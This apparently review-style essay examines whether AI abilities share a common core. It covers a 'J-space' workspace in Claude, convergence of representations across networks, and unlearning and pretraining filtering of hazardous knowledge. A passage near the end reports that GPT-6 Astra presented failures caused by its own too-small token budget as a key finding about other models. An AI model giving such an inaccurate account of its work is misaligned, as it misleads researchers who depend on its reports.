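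A similar test used line length, which Claude has to track to break lines of text in the right place. No numbers appeared in the lens while Claude was tracking it. When the researchers asked Claude for the length, numbers appeared, and replacing those in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not affect where Claude broke lines.

To find out which abilities need the J-space, the researchers removed its ten most active directions at every token position across a range of layers, but kept the directions for tokens the model was likely to output next. They tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks and used an unmodified Haiku 4.5 for comparison.

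| Effect of removing J-space activity | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost none, even with the heaviest removal | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| Fell well below the smaller model | Multi-step reasoning, analogies, translation, decoding a cipher, summarising, trivia questions, writing sonnets |
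| Depended on how the model answered | School mathematics, which suffered much less when the model wrote out its working |

Writing out the steps helps a model because each token it writes becomes part of its input. Once it has written "spider", it can read the word back and needs only one more step to find the number of legs. If it answers immediately, it must do both steps in a single pass through its layers, carrying "spider" from the first step to the second in its internal activity. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing the steps down reduces the need for an internal workspace to hold them.

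The researchers interpret the results as a division between flexible and automatic processing, but the tasks also differ in whether the model has to produce something that the prompt doesn't contain. It has to in the seven most affected tasks. In all five unaffected tasks, the prompt supplies the possible answers or the text that contains them, or the model only has to choose a label. Trivia questions don't fit the researchers' account well, because many need only a single fact, and the researchers count one-step recall as automatic elsewhere. They acknowledge that they can't yet predict whether a new task will need the J-space.

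The researchers removed different directions at each token, depending on which were active, whereas an ordinary ablation removes the same directions throughout. A translation might have lost the direction for "river", and a cipher the direction for a letter. The damage therefore shows that both tasks depend on the same kind of representation, but it doesn't show that they share particular parts.

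### One channel or many?

Tasks that interfere with each other provide better evidence for a single channel. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude copy a sentence while thinking about citrus fruits and doing a calculation. At tokens where either the fruits or the calculation appeared in the lens, the other appeared 9 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent in a control that used separate prompts. The result of the calculation reached the top of the lens in 72 per cent of trials, down from 95 per cent when the calculation was the only extra task. But two simple concepts, such as fruits and farm animals, hardly interfered with each other. The space for unrelated items is also small. As Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at any time, and only one or two in any single layer.

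The researchers also found parts of the network that seem to serve the J-space as a whole. They selected the 1 per cent of attention heads in the middle layers that copied J-space directions most strongly and faithfully from one token to another. They then planted concepts in Claude's activity and asked it to report them. Switching off the selected heads cut the rate of correct reports from 54 to 9 per cent, but changed Claude's ordinary next-token predictions at only 5 per cent of positions. Switching off random heads did not reduce correct reports. The selected heads are shared machinery, though the researchers tested them on reports of planted concepts and a few other behaviours, not on the fourteen tasks.

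In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, written at Anthropic's invitation, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues (2026) accept that some representations are unusually accessible to the rest of the network. They are less sure that these representations form a unified stream, in which common mechanisms control what enters and how it affects everything else. Some might be accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, with little influence on one another. The attention-head scores are averages, so each head might carry only part of the J-space. They also point out that the lens selects directions with large effects on later output, which could explain why these directions have such wide influence even if each exerts it in a different way.

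That last objection weakens the amplification measurements, in which the network amplifies J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. It does less to weaken the evidence from interference between tasks, because separate channels would have no obvious reason to interfere. Still, the interference was modest, and the lens may capture only part of the structure whose capacity it is measuring.

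In the same collection, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain version of the theory, call the finding a landmark, but they also describe important differences. They expect the brain's workspace to depend on special neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space is spread over the same units that do everything else. Loops between brain regions sustain activity in the human workspace, but a transformer processes each token in one direction, from the first layer to the last. The layers and the text the model has already written may partly substitute for these loops.

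They also proposed a test based on conditioning experiments, in which people and animals apparently need the workspace to connect two events separated by a delay. Anthropic's version uses word sequences in which the first word, such as "violin", determines the last, such as "river". In preliminary results, removing J-space activity made it harder for the model to predict the last word when other words came in between, but not when the two were adjacent. This fits the idea of a channel that holds information until another part of the network uses it.

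### Replication and the limits of the lens

Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internals of language models, reports in his commentary that he replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another company. The J-space is therefore unlikely to be unique to Claude. Nanda considers the evidence for a working memory overwhelming, but doubts that every detail will hold in other models.

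Nanda also looked for simpler explanations. For example, a model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general sense of "Frenchness" with the idea of a capital and reach Paris in one step, without first identifying France. He thinks the difference in timing between the two kinds of swap makes this unlikely in Claude. But in some of the Qwen prompts he examined, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the unspoken step, so those cases don't rule out the one-step explanation.

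The lens is crude. It has a direction only for concepts that are single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as the fragment "black". It also produces an unordered list, so a reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model connects them, although reasoning depends on such connections. The researchers can't make sense of some readings, and they don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space or how the J-space changes with a model's size. The J-space is present before developers train a model to be an assistant, so learning to predict text is enough to produce it.

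### A shared channel and a shared method

These results support the third version of the clustering hypothesis, shared mechanism, more strongly than most studies of individual circuits do. A common format connects reasoning about animals, countries, arithmetic and rhyme, and at least some of the same attention heads carry it. This could explain how a network with specialised neurons for different domains can still combine their results.

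A network could use a shared workspace and still solve these problems in different ways. A model can use written working for a proof, a recipe or a sales pitch, but that doesn't show that the three require the same skill. Nanda argues that any network that computes in several steps has to store its intermediate results somewhere, and that a common format is efficient when many circuits produce and use the same concept. Both points would also be true of a large collection of separate tools. Hanson's toolbox needs a way to connect old modules in new patterns, and the J-space looks like a good candidate for part of it.

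The common core would have to lie in the operations that use the workspace, or in whatever selects the next operation. A few experiments come close to examining these. The direction for "doubled" represents an operation rather than a fact, and in another test, swapping the directions for "repeat" and "switch" reversed Claude's choice between two options. But the lens detects only the representation of an operation, not the circuits that carry it out. To test for a common core, researchers would have to trace those circuits in problems with different subject matter, such as a proof and a negotiation, and see whether the same circuits are used to propose a step, check it and choose the next.

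## Do separately trained networks arrive at the same structure?

Nanda found the workspace in Qwen as well as in Claude, although different companies trained the two models. Most of the evidence so far has been about what a single network reuses across tasks, but this finding is about a similarity between networks. Soares's attractor well is supposed to pull in systems from many starting points. If that is why capabilities cluster in mind-space, networks with different starting weights, data and designs should end up alike in whatever gives them their abilities. Finding that they are alike wouldn't prove that their capabilities come from one shared structure, though, since they might all have learned the same separate tricks.

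### How to compare two networks

The 500th neuron in one network has no special relation to the 500th in another, so researchers can't compare their activity neuron by neuron. Instead they compare which inputs each network treats as alike. Suppose three networks process pictures of a red car, a blue car and a tomato, and we measure how similar each network's representations of them are:

| Pair of pictures | Network A | Network B | Network C |
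|---|---|---|---|
| Red car and blue car | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Red car and tomato | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Blue car and tomato | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

One common measure is the mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each item, we find the k closest items in each network and work out what share of them match, then average over the items. With k = 1, networks A and B have an overlap of 1, because in both networks the red car is closest to the blue car and the other two pictures are closest to the red car. Network C, which goes mostly by colour, puts the red car closest to the tomato but agrees with A about the other two, so its overlap with A is 2/3. This is not far above chance. Two unrelated networks would score 1/2 on average, because each picture has only two possible neighbours. With n items, the chance level is k/(n − 1).

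The overlap ignores distances. A and B have the same neighbours, but their columns correlate at only 0.75, mainly because B puts the tomato closer to the red car. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole pattern of similarities, so it is sensitive to such differences. Its scores range from 0 to 1.

Model stitching tests compatibility more directly. Researchers join the first layers of one network to the last layers of another and train a simple layer in between to convert one representation into the other. If the hybrid works well, the first network's representation apparently contains the information that the second network's layers use. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes how Lenc and Vedaldi used this method in 2015 to connect a network trained to recognise objects with one trained to recognise places. Early layers were more interchangeable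 than later ones.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that capable networks are converging on a shared representation, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. According to the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and networks trained on either come to represent the statistics of that world.

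Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks that differed in design, data and training objective. Networks that did well on many visual tests resembled one another closely, while weaker ones were more varied. The researchers then took captioned pictures from Wikipedia and gave the pictures to image networks and the captions to language models. For each item, they compared its nearest neighbours, the other items a network represented as most similar to it. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the image networks, although it had trained only on text. The highest overlap was 0.16, far above the chance level of about 0.01 but far below a complete match of 1. The researchers leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

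Researchers have suggested three reasons why networks might become more alike as they grow and train on more tasks. First, fewer representations work well enough for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for networks to differ. Second, larger networks can get closer to the best representation, though this assumes that a single best one exists. Third, networks are biased towards simple solutions, and this bias seems to be stronger in larger networks, so they should settle on similar solutions among those that remain. These are good reasons to expect *more* resemblance as networks grow, but a smaller set of solutions can still contain very different ones.

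Huh and colleagues also prove that convergence happens in an idealised world. Their learner has to distinguish events that occur close together in time from randomly chosen pairs. It does this best if the similarity between events a and b is, up to a constant,

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur together. Events that coincide eight times as often as chance would predict therefore get a similarity of log 8. If every event corresponds to exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, a learner trained on pictures and a learner trained on sentences will arrive at the same table of similarities. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and no photograph expresses a belief in free speech, so the proof doesn't cover actual networks. The researchers did find, as their account predicts, that more detailed captions increased the overlap.

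### Larger samples and stricter controls

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some measures of similarity rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Longer lists of numbers produce more accidental agreement in CKA. Deeper networks also have more layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so a deeper network is more likely to get a high score by chance. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, recalculated the best match many times, and counted only similarity above the level found with shuffled captions.

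Before the correction, CKA between image networks and language models had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' quality. The correction lowered this to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks increasingly match in which things are neighbours, but not in the distances between them, much like networks A and B.

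The agreement about neighbours may also be crude. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the original test used only 1,024 pictures. In a collection that small, an image network and a language model may both match a car to another car because nothing closer is available. In a much larger collection, the image network can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between the image networks' and language models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For pairs of image networks or pairs of language models, it stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. Some of those pairs were closely related, such as two sizes of the same language model, so part of that stability is unsurprising.

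The overlap between pictures and text did not fall when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, reaching 10,000 in a collection of a million. Both kinds of network therefore seem to recognise the same broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions helped, but only up to 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues also tested newer language models than the original study had, and found that models with better scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer matched image networks more closely. However, they kept the image networks fixed, which may have limited the match.

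*From Plato to Aristotle*, by Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), argues that these studies disagree partly because they measure different things. An item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer among millions of items than among a thousand, so the larger test is stricter, and two networks can pass the smaller test but fail the larger one. Shi and colleagues also found a flaw in the shuffling correction, which tends to subtract the highest chance score from any of the layers, even if other layers matched best. In one family of language models, the correction turned a correlation of 0.68 between size and CKA into −0.85. When the researchers compared only the middle or last layers, chosen in advance, the correction did not reverse the trend. The disappearance of convergence in distances could therefore be an artefact of the correction, and the question remains open.

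*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proposes another refinement, that networks come to share relations between items on both small and large scales, even where the distances between items differ. Its evidence for the large scale uses the shortest set of links that connects every item. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the links that image and language networks shared were between nearest neighbours, so this measure mostly repeats the small-scale one.

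### Shared data, design and starting point

Networks may also be similar because their makers use similar data, designs and training objectives. Comparing networks trained on pictures with networks trained on text helps, because all three differ. But people chose what to photograph and what to write about, so agreement on broad categories may reflect those choices. Networks trained on the same kind of data agree much more closely.

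The most impressive example involves text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent passages so that a computer can search for similar ones. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a translator between the embeddings of different models without using any passage embedded by both. It converts both kinds into a common format and back. They trained a second network to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, and trained the translator to produce embeddings that the second network classifies as genuine. They also trained the translator to preserve the similarities between passages, and to recover the original embedding after translating it into the other model's embedding and back.

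When the models were built on different base networks, the right embedding was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translated one in 82 to 100 per cent of cases. This would hardly be possible unless the models arranged texts in much the same way. But all of them had been trained to place similar texts close together. The success rate also fell to between 1 and 60 per cent on medical records, which were unlike the translator's training text, and to between 0 and 35 per cent for translation into the embeddings of CLIP, a model trained on both pictures and text.

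A common origin can matter a lot. Three of the models in the same experiment were built on the same base network, BERT, and their embeddings matched at least 99 per cent of the time without translation.

Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) make a bolder claim about the weights themselves. In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, they examined more than 1,200 networks and reported that, within any one design, the weights of networks trained for different tasks vary mainly along a few shared directions. They found these directions with a form of principal component analysis, then rebuilt networks from them. Five image networks left out of the analysis scored 87.8 per cent when rebuilt from 16 directions, compared with 91.3 per cent originally.

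Much of the collection, however, consists of modified versions of the same models, including 500 sets of small adjustments to a single language model, Mistral-7B. Networks that start from the same weights and change only a little should have a lot in common. A better test used nine image networks trained from scratch on different datasets. When rebuilt from shared directions, they averaged 77.9 per cent on unseen tasks, compared with 81.0 per cent for the originals. The sample is small, but common starting weights can't explain the result. Kaushik and colleagues have no method for comparing networks with different designs, and suggest that design may matter more than the other influences. The shared directions also needn't hold the networks' abilities, which could lie in how each network combines them.

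*Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) tests how overlap in data and overlap in task each affect the similarity of two networks. To vary the data, the researchers trained pairs of networks on datasets with a chosen proportion of examples in common. To vary the task, they used one set of images, each containing a coloured shape and a digit, and changed only the labels. One network might learn to name the shape while the other learned to name the digit, or both might learn to name everything. In nearly every case, networks were more similar when their data or tasks overlapped more, and the effect was strongest when both overlaps increased together. Data and task therefore both influence similarity, but even the datasets with no examples in common came from the same source, so the experiment can't show how similar networks would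 be if they had learned from entirely different material.

Networks can score as highly similar because of their architecture alone. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) found an average similarity (CKA) of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. Any claim that training makes networks alike therefore needs a comparison with untrained networks.

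Starting weights can matter too, even with unlimited data. Shi and colleagues proved this for a very simple network that learns to reproduce its input. The network can stretch some distances in its hidden layer and undo the stretching in the next layer without changing any output. Under idealised gradient descent, the starting weights determine the amount of stretching, so more data doesn't make two networks' distances agree, but a penalty for large weights does. Several of their theory's predictions failed in more realistic networks, so it's unclear how often starting weights have this effect in practice.

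Networks can also be compared with brains, though they have less in common with brains than with each other. Huh and colleagues note that filters for edges at particular angles are common in both animal vision and image networks, and that networks' later representations also resemble those in the brain to some extent. Evolution and gradient descent have apparently produced some of the same solutions to the same problem. But finding edges is an early step in vision, far removed from abilities like planning or proof. Koepke and colleagues prefer a comparison from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who held that each species lives in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*, such as a tick's world of warmth or a bat's world of echoes. They think image networks and language models also have different worlds, which overlap only in outline.

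### Do similar representations mean similar methods?

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed simple two-layer networks and found that two of them can use similar representations to produce different behaviour, or behave alike with different representations. The skull networks that Kumar and colleagues compared are an example of the second case. However, Braun and colleagues also found that networks whose behaviour survives small random changes to their weights have much less freedom and must represent what the task requires. If practical training favours such robust networks, representations may be a better guide to function than the general result implies.

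Stitching can be misleading, even though it seems closer to testing function. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched image classifiers to networks trained for entirely different tasks on other kinds of data, and even to clustered random noise. The joining layer presumably only had to learn which label to give each cluster. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) reports that the method can even rate other layers as more similar to a given layer than that layer is to itself. This happens because the joining layer learns to produce whatever activity makes the hybrid score well, including activity quite unlike anything the second network normally receives. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* adds that two networks can be compatible while relying on different cues. One might recognise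 a fire engine by its shape and the other by its colour, and the difference would show only when the two cues conflict, as with a blue fire engine.

Usama and Chang looked for shared reasoning in 16 language models from eight families. They gave the models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They then divided each model's layers at the point where its activity began to indicate whether it would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They concluded that the models take in problems in a similar way but reason about them differently.

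The first number is less impressive given the 0.864 for untrained models. The second doesn't necessarily reflect reasoning either, because the last layers prepare the next token and the models had different vocabularies. The comparison also covers only the last token of each problem, so it leaves out any steps the models would have written out.

Usama and Chang also found that in science, common sense and misconceptions, the models' representations were more alike on problems that most models got wrong. The pattern reversed in mathematics, where CKA was 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. They suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to use similar ones. They call this a guess made after the fact, and the cues that Nikankin and colleagues found show that a model can add correctly without a general method. But if the guess is right, networks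 converge when a problem has essentially one good solution, and we would expect much less convergence in persuasion or business strategy, where problems have many.

They also used a detector trained on one model's activity to predict whether another model would answer correctly. It was right 66 per cent of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9 per cent from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the activity that the detector relied on changed between 1.5 and 5.5 per cent of answers. The models therefore share a weak signal of whether an answer will be correct, but it plays little part in producing the answer. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues more generally that correlations between networks can't establish what their representations are about, and recommends studying how a network uses a representation in a task.

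### The designs that training reaches

All of these comparisons cover a small part of the range of possible minds. The networks learned by gradient descent, mostly from pictures and text made by people, and many have the same basic design. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim for human-like systems and that the available hardware favours some designs over others. Both factors would make networks converge even if very different kinds of intelligence were possible. Huh and colleagues also limit their hypothesis to systems trained for many tasks, since a program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common.

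Training can also miss a good design, as gradient descent did with the well-organised network for drawing a skull that Picbreeder's visitors had bred. So even if all trained networks were alike, this might only mean that training had led them to the same easily reached design.

This limitation hardly matters for a forecast about the next language model, whose makers will probably use similar data and methods, but it matters a great deal for the claim that *any* strong enough training process produces the same core. To test that claim, researchers could train networks of different designs on material with no common source, such as human text for one and a simulated world with its own physics for another. They could then give both networks an unfamiliar kind of problem and compare how quickly, and by what steps, each learns it.

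## Can one capability be removed without harming the rest?

Comparing networks can show what they have in common, but not which of their abilities depend on one another. Removing an ability tests this more directly. If a network's chemistry and programming abilities rely on the same structure, removing chemistry should damage programming, but if they are separate, a precise enough removal should leave programming intact. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tests this by changing how models are trained, to vary how much structure the knowledge to be removed shares with the rest. It links more sharing to more damage, but a stated limitation is that the changes in training may also have altered other properties of the models.

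If programming suffers when another ability is removed, the cause may be a clumsy removal rather than shared structure. An ability that seems to be gone may also still be there. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, edited models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to remove facts about geography. After the deepest edits, the models ranked the true completion of a sentence first only 47 to 60 per cent of the time. But when asked about each possible answer separately, they always gave the right one the highest probability of "yes".

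### Double dissociation

Psychologists face a similar problem with brain injuries. A patient may lose the ability to solve logic puzzles but still be able to name objects. The two abilities may be separate, or both may draw on one resource that puzzles need more of. If puzzles take 80 units of it and naming takes 40, an injury that leaves 60 units will destroy only the ability to solve puzzles. But no injury to that resource could destroy naming and spare puzzles. Psychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one patient loses only one of the abilities and another patient loses only the other. For example, some people can recognise objects but not faces, while others can recognise faces but not objects. Each ability must rely on something the other doesn't need, though the two may still share a great deal, such as the early stages of vision.

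People also seem able to lose much of their language and still reason. *Large Language Models* (2023), a paper on whether such models understand anything, gives the example of people with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. Some of these people have very limited language but can still compose music, solve logic puzzles and work out what other people are thinking.

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald et al., 2023) applied this distinction to AI. It separated formal competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is the ability to understand and use language in the world. Models at the time were surprisingly good at the first but unreliable at the second. They have since become far better at reasoning, but the paper also suggested that a model with both competences might need separate mechanisms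 for them, as people have.

The evidence is mixed. Hanna and colleagues found little sign of a single language network in models with up to 8 billion parameters. But Han and colleagues found something close to a double dissociation in larger models, where interfering with the neurons for language mostly damaged language, and interfering with those for mathematics, logic and code mostly damaged those abilities.

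Evidence from humans is a poor guide to which abilities can be separated in a network. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports that damaged language models don't reproduce the human pattern of symptoms, which suggests that the pattern comes from how the brain is organised and not from language itself. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) adds that two abilities can use separate mechanisms in adults without having developed separately. A network might likewise learn to reason from text and later reason without the parts that handle grammar. Separating thought from language also doesn't count against a common core, because the core would be part of thought. Evidence against it would have to show that different kinds of thinking can be separated from each other.

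### Leaving a subject out of training

Developers can also prevent an ability from forming by filtering the pretraining data, which they do mainly to keep dangerous knowledge out of their models. Strictly, filtering tests transfer rather than shared mechanism, because it shows whether a model can learn the missing subject from the remaining text, and whether it needed the removed text to learn other subjects.

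*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Its stronger filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological weapons, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. The filtered model did no better than chance on hazard questions when it had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. Its scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not noticeably fall.

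The filtered models could still answer hazard questions when given a passage containing the answer. They lacked the facts, but they had evidently learned from other text how to read a technical passage and use it.

Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on a hazard test fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the model lost a third of its small advantage over guessing. Harmless abilities did not decline significantly at that setting. Stricter filters mainly reduced ability in ordinary chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the filtered material.

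Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found the same kind of gradient around medicine. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering individual medical tokens out of the data instead of whole documents. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, and it scored near chance on two medical exams. One filtered model wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. The largest model did slightly worse than normal in biology, but other subjects were unaffected.

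The gap in medicine widened as the models grew, though we might expect it to narrow if larger models had a stronger general ability to work out medicine from biology and chemistry. But once the researchers gave them medical text, larger models caught up with extra training that was a smaller fraction of their original training. General progress did not give the models the missing facts, but it made those facts easier to learn, as we would expect if what carries over is mostly an ability to learn.

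### Confining a subject to removable parts

Filtering works badly when nobody has labelled all the relevant text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, instead trained a network to keep one subject in parts that they could later delete. The network had 254 million parameters and learned from English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove:

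1. In each layer, the researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons for biology.
2. When the network read a biology article, it used all its weights, but training changed only the reserved ones.
3. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved parts off, so that the network learned to manage without them. The remaining articles trained it normally.
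4. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

The finished network was worse at biology than networks that had the same general performance but were trained on filtered data. An ordinary network could have matched its performance on general subjects with about 5 per cent less computation. The loss was larger in subjects related to biology. In medicine, chemistry and environmental science, the network did worse than one trained on all the data, but better than one trained on data that excluded those subjects as well as biology.

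In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a network on children's stories in English and Spanish, confining Spanish to the reserved weights. Even with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish text unlabelled, the rest of the network learned no more from it than an ordinary network would have learned from 2 per cent of that text. Unlabelled Spanish mostly changed the reserved weights, apparently because those weights were already handling Spanish.

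These results show that training can separate a capability with little harm to the rest of the network, but not that ordinary networks are already separated this way. Training on the biology articles could also draw on everything the network had learned elsewhere, but couldn't change it. Deleting the reserved parts therefore removed what was specific to biology and left any shared structure in place, so the limited harm is compatible with extensive sharing.

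The networks were tiny by current standards. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies a related method to much larger models, with 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. But the method removes unwanted behaviours, not knowledge, and confines them to small additions to an already trained model.

### Separating memory from reasoning

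*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) looks for a division that arises in ordinary training. It uses the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction. If a network has memorised a text, small changes in certain directions ruin its recitation, so the curvature in those directions is high for that text. But each memorised text depends on different directions. A direction with a curvature of 100 for one text in a thousand and zero for the others averages only 0.1, while a direction with a curvature of 2 for every text averages 2. High average curvature therefore marks directions that matter for many inputs, while memorised material depends on directions with low average curvature.

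The researchers removed the flatter directions from three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, and tested it again.

| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The damage to mathematics could be very specific. In a word problem about three flocks of sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its score on a hard mathematics test fell from 23.4 to 15.8 per cent, while its score on computer science questions from the same collection hardly changed.

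The dissociation is striking, but it runs in only one direction. The method ranks directions by how widely the network uses them, so removing the *most* curved ones would presumably damage nearly everything. The ranking also makes the survival of broadly useful abilities unsurprising, so the loss of arithmetic is the more informative result. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorised the sums or needed narrow, precise mechanisms to calculate them, but either would be consistent with the collection of numerical cues that Nikankin and colleagues found. The edit also did some general damage, raising the model's perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8.

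The curvature results suggest that what a network uses rarely is easier to separate from the rest than what it uses often. This differs from the division between facts and skills that the filtering experiments seem to support. Arithmetic, a skill, suffered more than factual recall did. Among facts, the most common kinds, such as a country's largest city, were barely affected, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78 per cent.

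### Has anyone removed a skill?

A skill is harder to target than a fact because no list of documents contains it. *Position* (2026), a paper on the meaning of "unlearning", uses the term "derived capabilities" for abilities that extend beyond the examples that produced them, such as reasoning skills learned from worked solutions. Stopping a model from repeating those examples is not enough to remove their influence.

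*SCALPEL* (2026) describes attempts to remove 24 capabilities, one at a time, from a model with a billion parameters through small edits to its weights. The table shows four of these capabilities. Before the edits, the model's perplexity was 11.12 and its average score on a broad set of other tests was 0.497.

| Capability targeted | Its score before and after | Perplexity after | Broad score after |
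|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 82.5% → 57.5% | 11.05 | 0.513 |
| World knowledge | 76.3% → 65.8% | 12.36 | 0.454 |
| Language understanding | 100% → 96.7% | 13.55 | 0.477 |
| Language generation | 100% → 77.8% | 50.60 | 0.415 |

Weakening the model's translation skill did no measurable harm to its other abilities, while a smaller loss of world knowledge did some. Weakening language generation did the most harm, as we would expect, since nearly every other task requires it. None of the four removals was close to complete, so removing these abilities entirely could do much more harm.

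Proud and Fram tried to remove Qwen3-8B's ability to write Perl while keeping its ability in two related programming languages, Python and Bash. They tested each language by running the programs the model wrote. When they edited a single layer, all five runs removed more than half of the model's Perl ability, while Python and Bash each lost less than 10 points. When they edited several layers, at most two runs in five met the same criteria. In a separate set of runs that edited every layer, Bash ability dropped too much before Perl ability had dropped enough, even though the researchers had tried to preserve Bash. Abilities that researchers remove after training often return with very little further training, so even the single-layer edits probably blocked much of the Perl ability without deleting it.

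Withholding a skill from the start avoids that ambiguity. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained small chess models on games in which nobody gave check. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the move the human player had chosen above all other legal replies 65 to 68 per cent of the time, compared with 68 to 71 per cent for models with full training. They had learned most of what makes a reply good from other positions, but not the rule that a player must answer a check. A similar model, which had seen replies to check but had not been trained to predict them, put about half its probability on moves that ignored the check.

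The researchers then gave models like this one the missing training. Not counting a short warm-up, the models needed less than a hundredth as much data as a new network to reach the required level, so the missing skill was very close to the skills they already had. Learning an arbitrary rule of equal difficulty took 2.4 to 16 times as much data as learning the real one, so the saving did not come only from a general readiness to learn.

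Even so, the model relearned the skill piecemeal. Training on checks by a knight, which can't be blocked, raised the probability it gave to legal replies to such checks from 57 to 90 per cent. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, the probability it gave to legal replies fell from 39 to 35 per cent. If the model had learned the general idea of protecting the king, it should have improved at both.

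The same researchers withheld 97 per cent of the text about the programming language Rust from a model with 7 billion parameters. Only 18 per cent of the Rust programs it wrote compiled, compared with 45 per cent for an unfiltered model. But it closed half the gap in predicting Rust terms with 2.1 per cent of the data that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. Marosi and Antal compared models that were equally good at predicting other text, so these figures show how much the rest of the training contributed to Rust, but can't be used to measure how much withholding Rust harmed the model's other abilities.

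So developers can weaken or withhold a narrow skill, sometimes with little damage to others, but none of these experiments cleanly removed multi-step reasoning. It would be hard to filter out of training data, because people reason in proofs, recipes and court judgments. Removing J-space activity comes closest, but it also damaged translation and summarising. A common core would explain that, but so would a large set of tools that many tasks use. A double dissociation between two hard kinds of reasoning would be more informative. This would require one network that lost the ability to plan an experiment but could still prove theorems, and another with the opposite loss. Han and colleagues found neurons for physical and social reasoning that hint at such a division, but only in tasks with very short answers.

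## What do the uneven abilities of current systems show?

Researchers can make a network's abilities uneven by filtering its training data or damaging its parts, but today's commercial systems are already uneven. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a small experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra gave the models too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Yet GPT-6 Astra can solve almost every problem in one of the hardest mathematics tests. AI researchers call such a profile "jagged".

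### What each view predicts

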